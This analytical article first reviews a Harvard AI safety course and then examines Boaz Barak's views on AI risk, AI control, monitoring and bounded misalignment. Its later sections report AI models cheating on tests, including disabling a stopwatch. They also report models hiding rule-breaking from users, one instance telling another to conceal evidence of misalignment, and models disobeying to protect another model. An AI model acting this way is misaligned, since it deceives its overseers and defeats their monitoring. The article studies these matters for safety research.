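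Feedback was the weak point, although opinions differed widely. Twelve students rated it excellent and nine rated it fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote "Barely any feedback", while another found it thorough and helpful. Replications may have contributed to the problem, because a grader can mark a figure just by checking it, but helping a student whose figure is wrong requires finding out why.

Students spent an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class, and none of the 32 who rated its difficulty called it very difficult. One student reported working only an hour or two most weeks, plus 10 to 15 hours in total on projects and experiments.

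Of the 32 students who answered an evaluation question about whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and one chose "not at all". These answers don't show how many people moved into AI safety because of the course. One student said it had strengthened an existing wish to work in the field, and another praised the course but had no plans to switch research interests entirely. Measuring the effect would require asking students about their plans before the course and again a year or two later, and ideally asking applicants who just missed a place the same questions.

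### Complaints and proposed changes

The most common complaint was that the final project started too late. The projects weren't on the syllabus at the beginning of the semester, and one student unexpectedly had a second team project. Rinberg agrees that the projects should start earlier. Announcing them in early October would give students about eight weeks instead of four.

Students also wanted to know sooner how the staff would grade them. Although the midterm assignment was meant to be easy to check, one group had to ask shortly before the deadline how closely its results had to match the original paper. Rinberg recommends publishing the rubrics early and says that in the first year they weren't always ready when the assignments came out.

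Rinberg reports a complaint that the course was spread across several platforms. Students used Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for submissions and a separate website for the syllabus, with nothing on Canvas, Harvard's standard course system. The problem should be easy to fix, but Rinberg's recommendations don't include a remedy.

He also has no specific remedy for the complaint that the course lacked technical depth. Several students asked for problem sets, more mini-projects or more technical lectures, especially on interpretability. One had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that the class then consisted mostly of reading. Another described the course as "Fake, but in an interesting way". Students' backgrounds varied widely, and others found the course very technical. Rinberg thinks the number of assignments was right and would enforce the reading slightly more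 strictly. The students who wanted more technical work have the better case, because a workload of 5.5 hours leaves room for two or three short technical exercises, which would also give students earlier feedback.

### What another university would need

Staff time is probably the scarcest resource. Harvard had a professor and four teaching fellows for about 70 students, and Rinberg stresses that he spent a lot of time on the course. Most groups wanted to meet him because he knew the most about AI safety, so he had to strictly limit each meeting to 30 minutes. One round of meetings with 23 groups takes nearly 12 hours. One student wrote in Harvard's evaluation that a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments while Barak and the others were "rather tuned-out", though many other students praised Barak's teaching. A university copying the course should have at least two people who can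 advise on projects, or admit fewer students.

New staff can avoid some of this work by reusing the assignment descriptions, rubrics and list of project ideas that Rinberg has made public. He isn't certain the list was worth the effort, but he would make one again.

The computing budget is modest. If all 23 final projects claimed the full $500, the total would be $11,500, and midterm refunds for groups of three would add roughly $1,200. Harvard's students also received OpenAI credits, which another university might have to pay for. In a comment on Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at cG, apparently the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, invited faculty and graduate students at research universities to apply for funding and said the organisation might help with administrative costs.

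Rinberg doubts that relying so much on students' goodwill would have worked as well in an undergraduate course. But about half the class were undergraduates, so motivation and experience probably matter more than degree level.

The course's famous guest speakers are harder to copy. Rinberg believes the course could work well without them, but this is untested, and students repeatedly named the speakers as its main strength. A university without Barak's contacts could assign the recorded guest lectures as homework and use class time for discussion, which some Harvard students wanted more of.

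## Barak's views on AI risk

Barak publishes his opinions on AI risk separately from the course, on his blog, *Windows on Theory*, so another university could copy the course without sharing them. He writes there in a personal capacity, and most of his essays on AI carry a notice that the views are his own. He bases nearly all of his arguments on published research, history and his own judgement, and uses his inside knowledge of OpenAI mainly to offer impressions. In one comment, for example, he wrote that people across all of the company's teams had heard the "warning shots" about safety loud and clear. He admitted that he was obviously biased and didn't expect outsiders to take his word for it.

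### Six claims from January 2025

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak expected AI to reach the technical level of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to four years, mostly through larger versions of existing models. He made six claims and deliberately left out the caveats:

1. AI safety will not solve itself. Companies will pay for safety as the stakes rise, but too slowly. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold.
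2. An "AI scientist" will not solve it either.
3. Alignment means robust and reasonable compliance with rules, rather than love of humanity.
4. Detecting misuse is more important than preventing it. A terrorist whom a model refuses to help will look for help elsewhere, so somebody has to notice the attempt.
5. Interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Barak suspects that a model's internal workings are too messy for any description to be both understandable and highly reliable.
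6. Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

Some researchers hope to build an AI that can do expert research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI widely. Barak doubts this plan for two reasons. First, AI improves unevenly and companies deploy it as it improves, so by the time an AI can do expert safety research, powerful agents will already be at work throughout society. Second, safety, like computer security, needs many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea, and some layers take years to build. An AI that finds software flaws is of little use without a secure way to distribute the fixes. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of checking whether data has changed, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak would rather spend a fixed, large share of computing power on safety at all times than wait for an AI scientist.

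A reader objected that an AI scientist might have many insights instead of one. This is a fair point, and the argument then depends mostly on timing.

Barak thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. A hostile AI would likewise face many aligned ones, and defenders could hold it off if they had enough of the world's computing power. He concedes that intelligence may not help attack and defence equally. The comparison also assumes that most AI systems are aligned. Companies train their models by similar methods, so a fault in those methods could leave few aligned systems to defend against hostile ones.

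### Why he wants obedient models

Barak compares rules for AI to laws and professional codes. People trust doctors and lawyers partly because these professionals follow a code even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. He wants a model to follow the clear parts of its specification exactly, and elsewhere to do what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. It should turn to higher moral principles only to fill gaps. Humans would write the rules and decide when to change or break them.

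*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) develops this into a definition of solved alignment, in which an AI follows the words and intent of its instructions and accurately describes its reasoning and actions when people ask. Barak worries more about partial success than total failure. In what he calls the "uncanny valley", models are reliable enough for companies to deploy, but people discover their dangerous failures too late. He also warns against companies keeping their best models for internal research, because internal tests can't reproduce everything that happens in public use.

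An obedient AI would not act as Stanislav Petrov did, the Soviet officer whose refusal to follow procedure may have prevented a nuclear war in 1983. Barak accepts this drawback, but says it is partly why he fears government use of AI, since a state with an endless supply of obedient AI workers would have nobody to refuse an illegal order.

Commenters on *Machines of Faithful Obedience* questioned whether obedience is achievable. One argued that an AI determined to complete its current instructions would logically stop its users from giving new ones. Barak answered that an assistant sent to fetch coffee would have the common sense not to kill the person who asked for it. Another commenter pointed out that flawed feedback can teach a model a skill without making it honest, so a very capable AI may not be obedient. Barak agreed that the essay didn't justify his optimism and said he hoped experiments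 would.

Barak's definition would make obedience a model's sole goal, which is difficult in practice because developers also train for other things. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, which its author linked in the same discussion, lists four training objectives: predicting data, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems.

Barak has since put more emphasis on values. In a later comment, he said he was not an "intent alignment absolutist", because instructions can never cover every case and a model needs good values to interpret them. This is a smaller change than it sounds, since he had already allowed in his first essay for models to use moral principles to fill gaps.

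### Four fake graphs

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Barak used invented curves to show his impressions of the field. The capabilities curve rises exponentially. The alignment curve rises too, but too slowly for the growing stakes. The scheming curve stays low, which Barak considers perhaps the best news in AI safety because it means developers can use models to monitor other models. The curve for society's readiness for AI hardly rises. He described his own research as an attempt to make the alignment curve steeper.

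One reader asked about the scale of the graph's alignment axis. The capabilities axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies ability. If the alignment axis is linear, the graph implies that adding a fixed amount of alignment is enough to keep up with multiplying capabilities. If it is also logarithmic, a gap between actual and necessary alignment can look small on the graph but be large. Barak replied that he had been deliberately vague but that a logarithmic axis might make sense, and he agreed that the gap could "bite us".

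Suppose, for example, that every tenfold rise in capability requires a tenfold drop in errors, but developers achieve only a fivefold drop. After three such rises, errors should be 1,000 times rarer but are only 125 times rarer, so models fail eight times as often as they should. A logarithmic graph would show this as 2.1 of the 3 tenfold drops required.

Other readers thought the post too optimistic. One argued that developers train away the misbehaviour they find, so models will look better over time whether or not they are. Another said that the lack of scheming is not a trend, because researchers expect scheming mainly from more capable models. Barak answered that tests and monitoring have errors, but that the gap between observed and actual alignment isn't unlimited, though he didn't estimate its size. The objection about training is strongest for tests that developers use repeatedly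 and weaker for unexpected behaviour in public use, which is one reason Barak wants companies to keep releasing their models.

### Mass surveillance and OpenAI's military contract

Barak's other March essay followed a dispute over military AI. According to *All Lawful Use*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few hours later, Hegseth and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced an agreement to use OpenAI's models instead.

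In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak called Anthropic's possible designation terrible and said he would have preferred OpenAI to work on science, health and education first. But he supported the agreement's terms against domestic mass surveillance. His main worry is that AI could give a ruler a perfectly loyal bureaucracy. East Germany needed one percent of its population as informants, and AI could do their work. Barak imagines the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI agents ordering audits of their political enemies. Each agent could be aligned and still lack information about why its superiors had picked that taxpayer. He wants developers to track this risk as they track the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

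Commenters on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* doubted that the contract would restrain a government acting in bad faith. One argued that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, and that even 50% confidence in OpenAI's ability to prevent it would be hard to justify. Barak replied that a court case would probably expose the surveillance, and that spying on a whole population would require getting around the safeguards many times without detection. Asked about autonomous weapons, he said he was not adding anything to the company's blog post. Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that many outside experts were also sceptical of Altman's assurances.

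The commenter has the better argument. Barak's tax example depends on an AI being unable to tell a political audit from a routine one, and a monitor that sees one request at a time would have the same difficulty. It would need to find patterns across thousands of requests, and OpenAI may not be able to keep the necessary records of classified work.

### How things could go wrong by 2030

Barak's fullest account of AI risk is *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay based on a lecture. He imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or the world, and considers five overlapping explanations.

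| What went wrong | Example | Barak's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic misuse | A cyberattack or biological weapon | AI should eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers; he is less sure about biology |
| Loss of control | AI systems disempower or kill people | Possible, but warning signs should appear first |
| Concentration of power | A permanent underclass, or a democracy that turns authoritarian | Voters would not tolerate the underclass, but democracy itself is at risk |
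| Geopolitical shift | China becomes the dominant power | The US and its allies need more electricity and computing power, not only export controls |
| "Hot mess" | Many smaller failures combine | The likeliest of the five, if things go badly |

Barak is optimistic about cyber defence because the cost of programming is falling. Developers would no longer have to choose between new features and repairs, and a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works around the clock. He worries more about biological attacks because many people may be able to get the materials. He sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for better vaccines, protective equipment and screening of DNA orders.

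Barak compares the "hot mess" to the start of the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and resist new data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts a secret programme in response. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

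This category is likely almost by definition, since it covers any disaster without a single cause. Its breadth makes the prediction hard to test, as does the lack of a date. Barak says the disaster could equally come in 2035 or 2040. When a reader complained that this made his predictions impossible to falsify, he answered that he was not a superforecaster and that the reader should feel free to stop paying attention to him. The example is more useful than the ranking, because it shows how a safety measure can contribute to the disaster.

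### Control, distribution and a pause

The government's restrictions in that example illustrate a trade-off that recurs throughout the essay. Restricting AI to trusted groups makes misuse harder but gives those groups more power, while distributing it widely spreads power but makes misuse easier. Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and otherwise favours wide distribution. In *All Watched Over* (2026), which he wrote after a discussion with Altman, he argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a benevolent AI. He admires the 1970s hobbyists who brought computing from large institutions into homes. He admits that AI systems are instead becoming larger and more expensive, but believes that laws and institutions can still spread their benefits.

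To reduce the danger of concentrated power, Anthropic relies partly on Claude's character, and in its constitution it asks Claude not to help people seize power illegitimately. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on character is "doomed to fail". A model inside a classified system has too little information about the world to recognise a power grab, and he considers it undemocratic for a company to build an AI that decides when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens capable AI to check on the government. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it could be shown more secrets than a human inspector. But a government planning abuses has a strong reason to refuse the monitor access, so Barak's proposal depends on laws that give overseers access before a crisis.

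Barak has changed his position on pausing AI development. In March 2026 he called a pause neither feasible nor practical. In July he wrote that a verified pause should be among the policy options, and that researchers should work on verification. He finds the strongest argument for a pause to be that safety research could catch up. He still worries that developers could disguise training as ordinary use of a model, that companies could race for customers while development was paused, and that the current leaders could keep their lead permanently. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combined a pause with open research and wide access to AI. The proposal may explain some of his change in position, since it addresses his fear that a pause would concentrate power.

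### Bounded misalignment

Barak's confidence that loss of control would come with warnings depends on what he calls bounded misalignment. Today's models often fail, he says, but their failures stay related to the task. A model asked to repair a program might cheat on the tests or break an obvious rule to finish the task, but it does not pretend to repair the program while secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own. In a footnote, he says he has neither defined the term precisely nor shown that it describes most failures. He presents it as an impression and cites no internal OpenAI data for it.

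Developers regularly have one copy of an AI model check another. Barak thinks this works because each copy does the task given in its own prompt. He contrasts this with human twins, since a professor would be foolish to let one supervise the other's exam. A developer who wants more certainty can add monitors.

How much this helps depends on whether the monitors fail independently. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of bad actions. If their failures are independent, three monitors will all miss only 0.8% of bad actions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot. Then all three miss the 10% of bad actions in that blind spot, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest, so about 10.1% of bad actions escape all three.

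| Number of monitors | Missed by all, independent failures | Missed by all, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

If the monitors collude, they can miss everything. Barak's argument addresses collusion, but copies of one model can also miss the same thing without colluding. He suggests varying the monitors' prompts, though using models from different developers would probably make the monitors differ more.

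A commenter on *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argued that a failure can be related to the task and still be adversarial. For example, an AI told to maximise profit might seize power because power helps it make money. Barak replied that what matters for his purposes is whether models can monitor one another, which they can do if each follows its own prompt. This is a reasonable answer about detection, but it means a "bounded" failure could include an attempted takeover.

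He said two developments would change his mind. One is evidence that models pursue the same long-term goal whether they are acting or monitoring. The other is companies choosing to deploy AI as one entity that talks to everybody and knows everything, instead of as many agents with limited information.

### Undetected scheming and the incidents of 2026

A commenter on *Machines of Faithful Obedience* suggested that models might already be scheming too well for anyone to notice, or might start once they are capable enough to hide it. The commenter thought such models could pass a company's checks and that clear evidence might come too late. Barak replied in July 2026 that developers should monitor models throughout training to catch scheming while models are still bad at it. He also noted that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning that took 125 pages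 to summarize. He argued that a model that can plan at such length is already quite capable, and yet scheming hasn't appeared.

That is weak evidence, because solving a geometry problem gives a model little reason or opportunity to deceive. Good behaviour in tests for scheming may not carry over to ordinary use. The Decoder reported that models in a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research showed signs of detecting that they were being tested.

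Reports from 2026 mostly fit Barak's description. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Agents often cheated on the hardest tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task. An agent asked to speed up a program disabled the stopwatch instead. This is reward hacking, and it is bounded in Barak's sense because the agent was still trying to score well on its assigned task.

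The same is true of much everyday misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mainly criticises models for doing sloppy work and overselling it, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

Concealment is a more serious problem for his view. Wiblin notes in the 80,000 Hours article that models often seem to know that they are breaking instructions and hide it from users. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates how far an agent exceeded its permission separately from how much it tried to avoid detection. Separate ratings are useful because a model can stay on its task and still lie about it, and Barak's version of alignment requires accurate reports.

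OpenAI reported an incident that came close to collusion, in which one instance of a model tried to instruct another to conceal evidence of misalignment. When a commenter raised this, Barak answered that the detection was a good sign and that monitors remain useful because collusion isn't widespread. The monitoring did work in that case, but a list of detected incidents can't show how many went undetected. Developers could estimate this by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors report it.

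Case studies by Anthropic are harder to reconcile with bounded misalignment. In some of them, models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. The researchers were looking for such behaviour, so the cases show that it can happen but not how often. Even a rare case matters if the model involved is a monitor.

Barak thinks that bounded misalignment could cause great harm during recursive self-improvement. He treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously, and finds it hard to believe that it would stay exactly constant. Even small changes would compound over successive generations of models. Misalignment that starts at 100 on some scale would reach 259 after ten generations if it grew by 10% each time, or 35 if it shrank by 10% each time.

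Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment with enough investment and careful work, without new discoveries. But that reduction may not be enough. If each generation doubled the harm from each failure and cut misalignment by 10%, the expected harm would still be about 357 times greater after ten generations. Misalignment could also start to grow. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes how this might happen: people need cooperative AI to help them detect misbehaviour, so if oversight falls too far behind, they lose the help they need to catch up.
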